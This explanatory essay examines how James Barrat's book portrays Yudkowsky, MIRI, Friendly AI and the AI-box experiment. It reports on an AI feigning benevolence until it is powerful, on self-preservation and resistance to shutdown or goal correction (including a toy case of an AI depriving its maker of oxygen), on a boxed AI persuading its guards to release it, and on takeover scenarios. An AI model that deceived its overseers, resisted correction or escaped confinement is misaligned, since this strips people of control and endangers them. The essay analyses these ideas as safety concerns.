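# James Barrat's portrayal of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI and Friendly AI

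## Who were Yudkowsky and MIRI, and what did they mean by Friendly AI?

*Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* is a book by the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat about the danger that machines more intelligent than people would pose to human survival. Thomas Dunne Books published it in October 2013. It gave general readers an early account of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small nonprofit he co-founded. It also introduced them to Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humans and remain so as it rewrites itself, and to his AI-box experiment. In this role-play, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it.

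Barrat had by then spent about twenty years making films for National Geographic, the BBC, the Discovery Channel and public television. In 2000 he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke about AI. Kurzweil and Brooks struck him as "casually optimistic" about sharing the planet with intelligent machines, but Clarke told him, "I think it's just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind." Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, credited the Clarke interview with transforming Barrat's view of AI. In *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), Barrat retold Clarke's reasoning that humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures, so smarter machines would steer it in their place. Barrat began asking AI developers what could go wrong, and found too much material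 for a film. In November 2013 he told the website Science Book a Day that he wanted to bring awareness of the hazards into the mainstream, and he later described his intended readers as "a wide general audience with no technical background".

### The institute up to 2013

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "The Singularity" was a common name for the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, the institute's original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, delaying such AI would only lead to more deaths.

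Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in stages. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) traced it to a "huge philosophical blunder" at sixteen, when he thought he need only build a powerful self-improving process and set it running. He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. By June 2001 he had written a near-book-length treatment of it, but he still meant to press ahead with building an AI. He changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing what they would have done if anyone had made them work. Until then he had argued that a careful project could not afford to slow down, because careless rivals would overtake it. Now he thought that being the best project in the field would not help if the best project was also going to fail, and that he had to say he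 was not ready to write code. This is his own account, written six years later, though it fits the institute's dating of its turn to safety work, between 2000 and 2003.

For most of the following decade, the institute focused more on building an audience than on technical research. From 2006, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, many of them for Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson also wrote. The posts led to the community blog LessWrong, and the readers and writers of both sites became known as the rationalist community. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on subjects ranging from AI and robotics to regenerative medicine.

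Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30. When its staff asked researchers about the name, they said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan". The institute had passed its rationality training to another nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left it with research. Barrat's book came out eight months after the announcement.

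### Friendly AI, step by step

The case for Friendly AI uses four main terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as a human across most kinds of thinking. A superintelligence, which Barrat calls ASI, is far more capable than any human; MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, a process of rapid, repeated self-improvement. Barrat concluded from this that AGI would be only a landmark on the way to superintelligence, one that we "will probably pass" at great speed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced the idea of basic drives in 2008. He argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect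 itself, gather resources and improve itself, since all of these help it reach the goal.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, including systems far beyond human level. He ruled out any solution that depends on keeping the AI stupid or feeding it false beliefs, because it would fail once the AI outgrew it. He also told designers to assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force, that it might go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and that they must make no unrecoverable mistake in the first version. These assumptions are conservative, like an engineer's decision to build a bridge for tanks when most of the traffic will be minivans, but Yudkowsky also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. He conceded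 that too many such assumptions can make the problem impossible.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a hypothetical AI that programmers want to make people happy, and that they train by rewarding it whenever humans smile. While the AI is weak, it earns rewards by telling jokes and doing useful chores, which also make people happy. A far more capable AI could get the most smiles, by the measure it learned, by covering the solar system with microscopic smiley faces, and Yudkowsky expected an outcome of that sort.

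So clever a machine would probably know what its programmers had meant, but knowing their intentions would not by itself make it share them. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* makes the general point that values are independent of intelligence, so an AI at any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Nor does the smile-maximizer have to hate anyone. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) located the danger in indifference, since human survival takes energy and materials that the AI would have other uses for. The paper added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because being destroyed would end its plans. The programmers could therefore see good behavior in testing whether or not the AI was safe.

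The programmers might try a better goal and tell the AI to make people happy rather than make them smile. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) denied that such an English sentence can describe the values a Friendly AI needs. Someone has to turn "happy" into something a machine can measure, and if the measure is pleasure, the highest-scoring result may be a population of drugged, blissful blobs. Forbidding that leads to another bad outcome, like the one in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which Yudkowsky cites. In the story, robots keep people from all harm and leave them no liberty.

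In 2004 Yudkowsky gave the difficulty a rough mathematical form. He wrote what humans value as a sum, *U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …*, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. A list of ten principles gives the AI at best ten approximate copies, *V₁* to *V₁₀*. Where a copy differs from the original, the AI and the humans disagree. The larger loss comes from the terms from *U₁₁* onwards, which the AI ignores. If liberty and friendship are among them, it will give up any amount of either for a little more of something on its list. Yudkowsky granted that human minds do not really run on utility functions, so the formula is an illustration, not a proof. Arbital's *Complexity of value* holds that the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake would not fit into a page of computer code, but allows that nobody can establish this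 definitely without first settling what morality is.

Even if the programmers find the right goal, the AI has to preserve it while rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues spoke of a million consecutive code changes without a catastrophic one, and elsewhere Yudkowsky spoke of a billion. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a million changes and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million. Ordinary reliability isn't enough, which is why the institute wanted something closer to mathematical proof.

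The institute based its hope on an argument about Gandhi. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not now want people killed. An AI that can foresee the effects of changing itself should likewise refuse changes that would alter its goals. It might then be possible to guarantee what the AI is trying to do, even if nobody can guarantee that it succeeds. For example, an engineer who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue cannot tell whether it will beat Kasparov, but can tell that it searches for winning positions. In 2010 the institute could point only to theoretical toy systems with properties like these. The Gandhi argument also applies equally to the smile-maximizer, which would refuse to have its goal corrected. Yudkowsky expected that, in the ordinary case, an AI built with shallow insight would improve itself haphazardly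 and its values would drift until it became competent enough to make them permanent.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky answered that nobody should write the final goal by hand. In 2001 he had separated the *content* of Friendliness (making a given decision correctly) from its *acquisition* (being able to learn Friendliness) and its *structure* (wanting to learn it). He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that an AI with this structure could repair its programmers' mistakes about content. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should look for what he called coherent extrapolated volition.

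Yudkowsky explained volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's sense, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating volition means working out such choices from detailed knowledge of the person, including the kind of person he wants to become. In another example, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a man who hates nobody. The man Fred wishes to be would be horrified by the murder, so Fred's volition does not include it.

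The proposal applies this to everyone at once. The AI should aim at what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together. It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so agreement is not a majority vote. If the wishes are too chaotic to work out, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend the task or shut down rather than guess.

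Yudkowsky preferred this to a list of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, mainly because the people who write the list may be wrong. He had found no other proposal for AI morality whose author had asked what would happen in that case. An AI with the explicit values of 1800, he and his colleagues later wrote, might now be fighting to bring back slavery, and people today have no good reason to think their own moral education is complete. Rules also depend on what listeners already share. A human student can use human emotions to interpret ten commandments, but a machine built from scratch has none. Yudkowsky also thought it unfair for the programmers to choose the rules, because they were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Under his scheme, the first version of the goal is only a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wishes are against the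 whole arrangement, the AI replaces itself with something else or shuts down.

Robin Hanson disagreed. In a reply to *What I Think, If Not Why*, he argued that an AI devoted to the result of a process still serves the person who chose the process, and that many people would regard an attempt to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cuts a pie into equal shares is not morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie, even though both act on their own values. This addresses the charge of selfishness but does less to address consent, since the people who receive the shares never agreed to let him divide the pie.

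The proposal was also more tentative than its later fame suggests. Two days after drafting it, Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of it, left both versions in the text, and warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was designing a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by accident, as the smile-maximizer does. He considered this harder than choosing a worthy goal, and compared debating which values to install to planning the victory party before the revolution.

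### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Barrat's book used the name Friendly AI because the current term, "AI alignment", came into use only a year after the book. According to a MIRI contributor to the online discussion *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*, drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on October 23, 2014, but used "aligned AI" by November 20. In the final agenda, released that December, MIRI defined a smarter-than-human system as aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". The same contributor remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the word. Russell, asked at an event, said he had not coined it, though he did write about a "value alignment problem" in November 2014. A contributor to another discussion, *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"*, dates the term's widespread use to 2018, when a widely read newsletter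 and a new research forum adopted it.

"Friendly AI" and "alignment" differ slightly in meaning. MIRI's 2014 definition of alignment is close to Friendly AI because it requires the AI's goals to be good. Many researchers have since used "alignment" for the narrower task of getting an AI to try to do what its operators intend, whether or not those intentions are good.

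## How does the book present Yudkowsky, MIRI and the AI-box experiment?

In his first chapter, "The Busy Child", Barrat imagines an AI that runs on a supercomputer and keeps rewriting its own program. Each rewrite takes a few minutes and makes the AI 3 percent more intelligent. Its makers have let it gather a huge store of human knowledge from the internet. Then, expecting an intelligence explosion, they disconnect it from every network. The AI passes human level, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

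The makers begin to wonder whether they should have built in "friendliness" from the start. Barrat thinks it is probably too late, because the AI would not let anyone change its program unless it was certain that the change would help it reach its goals. By Omohundro's argument about basic drives, those goals also give the AI a reason to escape, though Barrat credits the argument here only to "AI theorists". The guards have a single rule, never to connect the machine to a network, and Barrat compares them to mice guarding a human prisoner. He expects them to fail, since they "have to lose just once". If they had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would more likely than not have given way by the seventieth. Once out, the AI could use self-copying molecular machines to turn the planet's matter into things it needs, and the heat from the process would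 destroy the biosphere.

Some of Barrat's arithmetic is correct. If each rewrite raises intelligence by 3 percent, multiplying it by a thousand takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. His figures for the molecular machines are inconsistent. Copying every minute and a half would produce 400 doublings in ten hours, but the 68 billion copies he gives for that time require only 36, or one about every 17 minutes.

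The assumption that the gains never shrink matters more. Yudkowsky explained why to the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose each improvement makes an AI clever enough to find another *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, an intelligence explosion follows, and if it is below 1, the process fizzles out. Barrat's steady 3 percent amounts to a *k* of 1.03. With a *k* of 0.97 and the same first step, the AI would never exceed twice its starting intelligence. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect an explosion, among them that computer chess had not run into diminishing returns at the human level, but he treated the value of *k* as a fact about the world that nobody had yet measured. The blogger Peter McCluskey (2014), reviewing *Our Final Invention* on his Bayesian Investor Blog, called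 the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours the weakest claim in the book. He wrote that many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider.

Barrat also warns readers against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human motives in things that lack them, but his storytelling undermines the warning. He writes of a "captive intelligence" that "wants its freedom", and tells readers to put themselves in its shoes. His argument doesn't depend on the AI longing for freedom, only on it having a goal that it could pursue better with more resources. A reader who remembers the prisoner and the mice may come away imagining a resentful machine.

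Barrat does not name Yudkowsky in this chapter, although its ending follows Yudkowsky's argument that the danger lies in an AI's indifference. Elsewhere in the book he quotes Yudkowsky's best-known statement of this argument, reproduced by the review site Fresh Fiction, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". In WXXI News' *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), Barrat said that he had originated some of the book's ideas but not most of them, and credited Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

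### The rumor and the rules of the game

Barrat called his second chapter "The Two-Minute Problem". Speaking to WXXI News in 2026, he remembered it as the "five minute problem" and said that AI experts would lecture for most of an hour and mention only at the end that the technology might destroy humanity. An institute that worked on that danger full time was therefore a discovery for him, and he learned of it through a piece of gossip.

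In an excerpt from the third chapter, published by Greater Kashmir as *Looking into the Future*, Barrat says that a friend told him about the AI-box experiment and "got a lot wrong about the lone genius and his millionaire opponents". Barrat traced the story to one of the institute's websites, learned that Yudkowsky had created the experiment, and e-mailed him to get the facts. The bets had been for thousands of dollars at most, not millions. The AI had won three of the five games, so it usually got out, "but it wasn't a blowout". The friend had apparently described a man who won nearly every time, for enormous sums.

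The game began as an answer to a common proposal. On a web page from 2002, Yudkowsky summarizes the dispute as a conversation. One person suggests sealing an AI in hardware that can communicate only with its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that an AI more intelligent than humans would persuade the programmers to let it out, since "humans are not secure". The first person cannot imagine this, because he could always say no. The second offers to test this by playing the AI.

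The two players talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The Gatekeeper may make any resolution beforehand and may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. He may even drop out of character, but he has to keep talking to the AI until the two hours are up. The AI player may argue dishonestly, but he may not offer the Gatekeeper money or anything else in the real world, or make real-world threats against him.

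Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI wins only if the Gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let it out. It does not win if its player tricks the Gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or if the Gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Several of the escapes that Barrat imagines for the Busy Child, such as hiding its own code in a gift of software, would therefore not be wins in the game. The game also has a single Gatekeeper with sole authority over the release, while Barrat's machine faces a group of guards.

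Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would not have given in. They cannot be sure of that if they do not know what happened to the Gatekeeper. The rule also prevents anyone else from checking how he won. He wrote the full rules only after the second game. The first two games had only the secrecy rule and the two-hour minimum, although he says he followed the restrictions on the AI's player in both.

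The first game took place in March 2002, with Nathan Russell as Gatekeeper, and the second in July, with David McFadzean. Yudkowsky had agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in, but both let it out. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to let it out too. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. Then he stopped, because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

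Barrat's figures agree with this record on all three points. His summary of the stakes as "at most thousands of dollars" doesn't show that two of the games were played for the price of a lunch. His statement that the game "had been held just five times" is right for Yudkowsky's own games, but other people have played it too.

### What five games can show

A single win is enough to refute the claim Yudkowsky set out to test. The Gatekeepers of 2002 had said they could not imagine being talked into releasing the AI, yet a human talked them into it using only text, so their confidence did not predict what they would do.

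Five games are too few to give a usable estimate of how often this would happen. Yudkowsky won three of them, or 60 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for his chance of winning a game runs from about 15 to 95 percent. Even that interval assumes comparable games against randomly chosen people. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated confining AI and could not imagine a superhuman AI persuading them. He relaxed this policy for the last three opponents, who seemed to him merely curious, and he decided when to stop playing.

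Both losses came in games with serious money at stake. Some readers on LessWrong concluded that Gatekeepers become much harder to persuade once they have something real to lose. That may be right, but even if the stakes had made no difference, there would have been a 30% chance that both low-stakes games were among the three wins. The kind of opponent also changed when the stakes rose, so the two effects cannot be separated.

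Since nobody outside the games has seen a transcript, some people have suspected that the players faked the results. Yudkowsky's later losses make that less likely, because someone faking his wins would have had no obvious reason to lose twice in front of the same audience. The losses are also evidence against the legend that he could persuade anyone. One Gatekeeper who let the AI out continued to support confinement as a safety measure, so whatever persuaded him was not a general proof that confinement is useless. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

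If an ordinary human can sometimes talk a determined guard into opening the box, a superintelligence that understands people far better should succeed more often, so a guard's confidence that he can resist is no safeguard. A real guard would also have to hold out for months or years instead of two hours, and a real AI could offer him actual cures or inventions, which the human player can only pretend to have.

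The experiment's weak point is that the Gatekeeper knows he is talking to a man at a keyboard and that nothing terrible will follow if he gives in. A real guard might believe he was risking everyone's life, and his employers could require several people to agree to a release or give him no power to release the AI at all. Yudkowsky listed a committee of Gatekeepers among the variants others might try, but he did not play it himself. His games therefore support the narrow conclusion that it is unwise to let safety depend on one person's resolve. They are much weaker evidence about confinement in general, which can also limit what the AI is able to do or whom it can talk to. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes incidents in which a technical barrier failed. The company's AI models reached outside systems during security tests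 because an internet connection was misconfigured, and they did not have to persuade a guard.

### Michael Vassar and the cult charge

Barrat introduces the institute through its president, Michael Vassar, whom he visited in a high-rise apartment. The excerpt in Greater Kashmir begins with Vassar's warning that people developing AGI need far more caution than they would with "Ebola or plutonium". Barrat describes him as a trim man of about thirty with degrees in biochemistry and business, who had co-founded a company that licensed music to film and television producers. Vassar had been thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology until 2003, when he met Yudkowsky, whose writing he had read online for years. Barrat is openly sympathetic, and was "pleased and amazed" that young, intelligent people were devoting their lives to the problem.

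Barrat calls MIRI a think tank "established to fight the extinction of the human race" by AI. That was not its original purpose, and the mistake leaves out the most interesting part of the story, Yudkowsky's change of mind. A general reader might well have found that change more persuasive than worry that had been there from the beginning.

Some other details were out of date when the book appeared. Barrat writes that MIRI organizes the Singularity Summit every year, but the institute had already given up the conference. He also calls the institute MIRI when describing Vassar's time in charge. The publisher's page for the book lists Vassar as a former president of the Singularity Institute and Luke Muehlhauser as executive director of MIRI, which suggests that Vassar stepped down before the name changed.

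Barrat does mention the institute's critics. He says that MIRI invited both believers and nonbelievers to speak at the Summit, including people who thought MIRI was "an apocalyptic techno cult". When he asked Vassar about this accusation, Vassar smiled and said that the people who came to work at MIRI were "the opposite of joiners", and that they had usually recognized the danger of AI before they had heard of the institute. Barrat doesn't challenge this answer and goes on to the AI-box experiment.

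Vassar only partly answers the charge that the group is a cult. He talks about how people arrive, but the charge usually also concerns how members treat their leader and handle dissent. His own history is also a poor example, since by Barrat's account he learned about MIRI and the threat from AI at the same time, after meeting Yudkowsky. The invitations to critics are better evidence, because a closed sect would have little reason to give its opponents a platform, but they concern a public conference rather than life inside the institute.

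Yudkowsky answered this kind of criticism differently. When Horgan asked him why it was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, he said that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalyzing the people who believe in them, because some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves without limit. By that reasoning, the institute could have been as odd as its critics thought and still have been right about AI. But his reply does not settle whether readers who could not check the arguments themselves should have trusted the institute's judgment.

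### The portrait of Yudkowsky

Barrat writes that he also hoped his conversation with Vassar would "smooth my final steps to Yudkowsky's front door". In the excerpt in Greater Kashmir, he says that some of the rumor was true and that Yudkowsky was "reclusive, stingy with his time, and secretive about where he lived". The account reads like a quest, in which a journalist hears a legend, corrects it, and works his way towards the hidden man behind it. Scientific American's review, *Our Final Invention*, connects Barrat's personal touch with his years of making documentaries, and the pursuit of Yudkowsky would suit a film. The title of the fourth chapter, "The Hard Way", probably refers to the one hint Yudkowsky has given about his wins, that he had no clever trick and did it the hard way.

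The description applies more to Yudkowsky's address and schedule than to his ideas. By the time Barrat wrote to him, Yudkowsky had published hundreds of blog posts, many about his own mistakes. He had posted the rules of the AI-box experiment and the names of his first two opponents, and he answered Barrat's questions about the later games. The game's design required both him and his opponents to stay silent about the transcripts.

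Barrat found it paradoxical that Yudkowsky put so much about himself on the web but wanted to keep other things private. McCluskey disagreed, arguing that Barrat's own examples strongly suggested Yudkowsky cared little for privacy in the usual sense and wanted to limit other people's ability to distract him. This explains more of the behavior than Barrat's version does. Someone who is "stingy with his time" has good reason to publish his thoughts but withhold his address, because visitors take up his time and essays he has already posted do not.

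McCluskey also questioned a smaller claim, that Yudkowsky "gave up reading for fun several years ago". He thought this would surprise anyone who had seen how often Yudkowsky mentioned works of fiction in his Author's Notes. The notes do not prove Barrat wrong, since Yudkowsky could have read those works long before. Still, the claim helps portray Yudkowsky as someone who had given up ordinary pleasures for his mission, and it seems odd given that he writes fiction. He told Horgan that he wrote it because nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience, and that at some parties he would introduce himself by talking about his stories.

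Horgan was far more skeptical of the ideas than Barrat, but he makes Yudkowsky seem more sociable. He first interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008, and it went badly because Horgan had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan later described him as "no one's follower". He wrote that Yudkowsky had never attended college and that his writing had "the arrogance of the autodidact", but that he was funny even when he was annoying. In their second interview, Yudkowsky answered questions at length about religion, college, tax policy and immortality, and his wife added comments.

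## Did Barrat think Friendly AI could succeed?

Barrat thought Friendly AI might be possible, but he doubted anyone would create it in time. In his first chapter, he calls the possibility and creation of Friendly AI "a big question and an even bigger task". He wants researchers to settle how a superintelligence would treat humans before they develop the technology for one. He writes that extinction is "not just possible, but likely" unless people begin preparing very carefully now. He gives no probability in the chapter.

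Barrat is gloomier in a later passage, quoted in a January 2014 review on the blog Quicksilber. He writes that human survival, "if it is possible", may depend on building AGI with something like consciousness and human understanding, "even friendliness". At a minimum, he adds, people would have to understand intelligent machines in such detail that there would be no surprises. In another passage, collected in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, he says that neural networks and genetic algorithms can never be "truly and verifiably" safe. Together, the passages imply that nobody could build a Friendly AI out of neural networks. This is the closest Barrat comes to calling the project hopeless, but his objection is to particular methods and leaves others open.

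His wish for human understanding in a machine also fits poorly with his other views. In a January 2014 interview with Smithsonian magazine, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he rejected Kurzweil's hope that people would stay safe by merging with AI. He said humans "aren't reliably safe" and that extra intelligence might multiply their aggression. The Quicksilber reviewer pointed out that some AI experts, including Jeff Hawkins, expect machines to be harmless because they lack human desires, such as the desire for power.

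Other skeptics were more definite. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* (archived in or after 2014), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel believed that nobody could create Friendly AI with current knowledge. He suggested a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" to hold back more dangerous machines until people solved the safety problems. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, the editors of *The New Atlantis*, thought that nobody could ever guarantee friendly behavior, because better software does not resolve ethical disagreements. Barrat shared some of their worry. He told Smithsonian that moral norms vary with culture, period and context, and asked how people who cannot agree on when life begins could tell a machine to protect it. This is a good objection to a list of rules, but a weaker one to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky designed so that programmers would not have to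 settle such disputes.

### Why he expected failure

Barrat insisted on building friendliness in first because he expected a superintelligent machine, like the Busy Child, to stop anyone from editing its goals. Yudkowsky gave a further reason on October 27, 2013, the month the book came out, at a meeting with Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (MIRI, 2014). In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he says that if an AI came to believe that things fall upward, its predictions would fail and the unaffected parts of the system could detect the error. But if a tenth of its values changed by accident, no prediction would fail, and the other nine-tenths might not detect a problem.

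This makes early mistakes harder to repair, but the makers can still repair them until the machine is able to resist. If that takes years, they can test and correct it along the way. McCluskey therefore wanted Barrat to consider an AGI that needs years to become superhuman, instead of writing only for readers he could convince that a badly built first AGI meant almost certain doom. He also asked whether someone who saw a 1 percent chance of the first AGI conquering the world should worry. The researcher Seth Baum, who reviewed the book for Scientific American and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, thought even a small chance deserved serious attention, as an asteroid impact does.

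Barrat continued to expect a fast takeoff, but his later version is slower. In *A conversation with James Barrat*, he argued in 2017 that the tools for creating AGI would probably include software that writes AI programs better than people do, so AGI would already have the means to improve further. By 2026 he expected a human-level machine's intelligence to double within days, or at most months. At one doubling a month, a thousandfold increase takes ten months, compared with two days for the Busy Child. That would leave little time to solve Friendly AI, but enough to notice that something had gone wrong.

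Barrat's next reason was Omohundro's theory, which predicts four basic drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Even a chess-playing robot, "without special precautions", would resist being turned off and break into other machines to copy itself. Barrat extends this reasoning, arguing that a machine that expects to last indefinitely may want to remove threats that are a thousand years away, and that humans will always be a possible threat.

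By "without special precautions", Omohundro meant that he was describing what happens by default, so his argument shows why designers need to work on friendliness but not whether they can succeed. His argument also assumes that a machine chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal. Barrat told WXXI News in 2026 that Omohundro had "proved mathematically", using the economic theory of rational agents, that AI will covet resources and resist being turned off. But a proof about ideal agents applies to a real machine only as far as the machine resembles one. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that an AI could start as "a big soup of heuristics" and later transform itself into such an agent, but Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed.

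Barrat also cited laboratory experiments. In one, by his account, an AI arranged for its maker to be left without oxygen because the maker planned to unplug it. He conceded that this happened "in a toy way". Such a result is evidence that an AI can act to protect itself, but it gives little indication of how often AIs would do so outside a staged test.

His complaint about black boxes has held up better. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and a genetic algorithm by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. Barrat wrote that people can see the inputs and outputs of both, but nobody understands what happens in between. He concluded that nobody can ever predict the output, which goes too far, since engineers can test a system and estimate how often it fails. If it passes 1,000 independent tests in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that its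 failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. They need about three million passes in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million.

Engineers cannot be certain how a system will behave in conditions they did not test, even after it passes three million tests. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees only for what they actually cover. He worried that a superintelligence would act in circumstances no weaker machine had faced. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust, and that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. If both men were right, people will not be able to verify the powerful systems.

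The last reason was competition. Barrat wrote that organizations in many nations were working towards AGI with "insufficient safeguards". He borrowed the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's comparison with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War standoff, but without its restraints. Rivals work in secret, so nobody knows who is ahead and everybody assumes that someone else is. Baum thought people could harness the economic and military pressures because destroying humanity is in no one's interest, but that helps only if the competitors believe they might destroy it.

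Barrat admitted in 2026 that he had wrongly expected the National Security Agency or another part of the government to reach AGI first, because of its large secret budget, and had not foreseen the role of private companies. McCluskey had already questioned Barrat's evidence that Google had an AGI project, which was little more than that Google thought AGI would be desirable. These errors do little to weaken Barrat's argument, since companies in a race can neglect safety as easily as governments can.

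### Would the machine know what its makers meant?

McCluskey thought Barrat had skipped a harder question, which was whether an AGI built without much attention to safety would follow a narrow reading of its goal, or become superintelligent, work out what its authors intended, and do that. McCluskey could imagine either. It is easy to program a machine to output chess moves that lead to checkmate, and turning the planet into computing hardware might help with that goal. It is harder to program one to ask a human judge whether it has won, but software clever enough to take over the world might be clever enough to handle the idea of a human judge. He complained that Barrat, like people on both sides, chose the answer that suited him.

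The 2013 conversation contains a reply of sorts. Yudkowsky brought up his smile-maximizer, and Steinhardt called it "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei also found it strange that programmers would give such a brittle goal to a machine with a detailed model of what makes people smile. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would fully understand the difference between smiles and happiness. He said the programmers would be the ones who misunderstood, because they had watched it produce happiness 10,000 times without knowing which goal it was pursuing.

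Steinhardt then argued that an AI would need a concept of people's actual desires to predict what they would do. Yudkowsky doubted this. He argued that a machine built to make paperclips would need to predict what people would agree to, including what they could be tricked into, but would have no reason to work out what they would want on reflection. His test case was whether Terri Schiavo was a person. She was an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over removing her feeding tube. A machine that was wrong about whether she was a person would make no false prediction, so experience would not correct it. Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought the category was a natural one that a machine could learn.

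Large language models have since provided some evidence for Steinhardt's view that an AI can learn human concepts without anyone defining them. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understand what a user means, even when the user puts it badly. But this does not show whether a far more capable system would care about those concepts, which was Yudkowsky's main point.

### Barrat's remedies

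Baum mainly criticized the book for being weak on solutions. He counted about half a chapter on what anyone could do, and compared the omission to one in *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change. He saw two options, designing safe AI and not designing dangerous AI, and suggested a ban on high-frequency trading as a possible first step toward the second. Barrat more or less conceded the point a few months after the book came out, when he began his answer with "Solutions" after Smithsonian asked him which questions remained unanswered.

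Barrat wanted governments and AI makers to form a partnership to share ideas about security, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency but with companies involved. He also called for a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where scientists who had suspended their research on recombinant DNA agreed on basic safety rules. He acknowledged that Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets, and that the Department of Defense would not want to open its laboratories to China. He hoped that public awareness would force them to do so, and in 2017 he still thought that informed citizens could make businesses consider safety and ethics alongside profit.

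Another problem with the nuclear comparison is that IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, but by Barrat's own argument, an inspector who examined a neural network could not tell whether it was safe. An agency could still limit who builds such systems or how large they are. That could delay dangerous AI, but it would leave the problem of Friendly AI unsolved.

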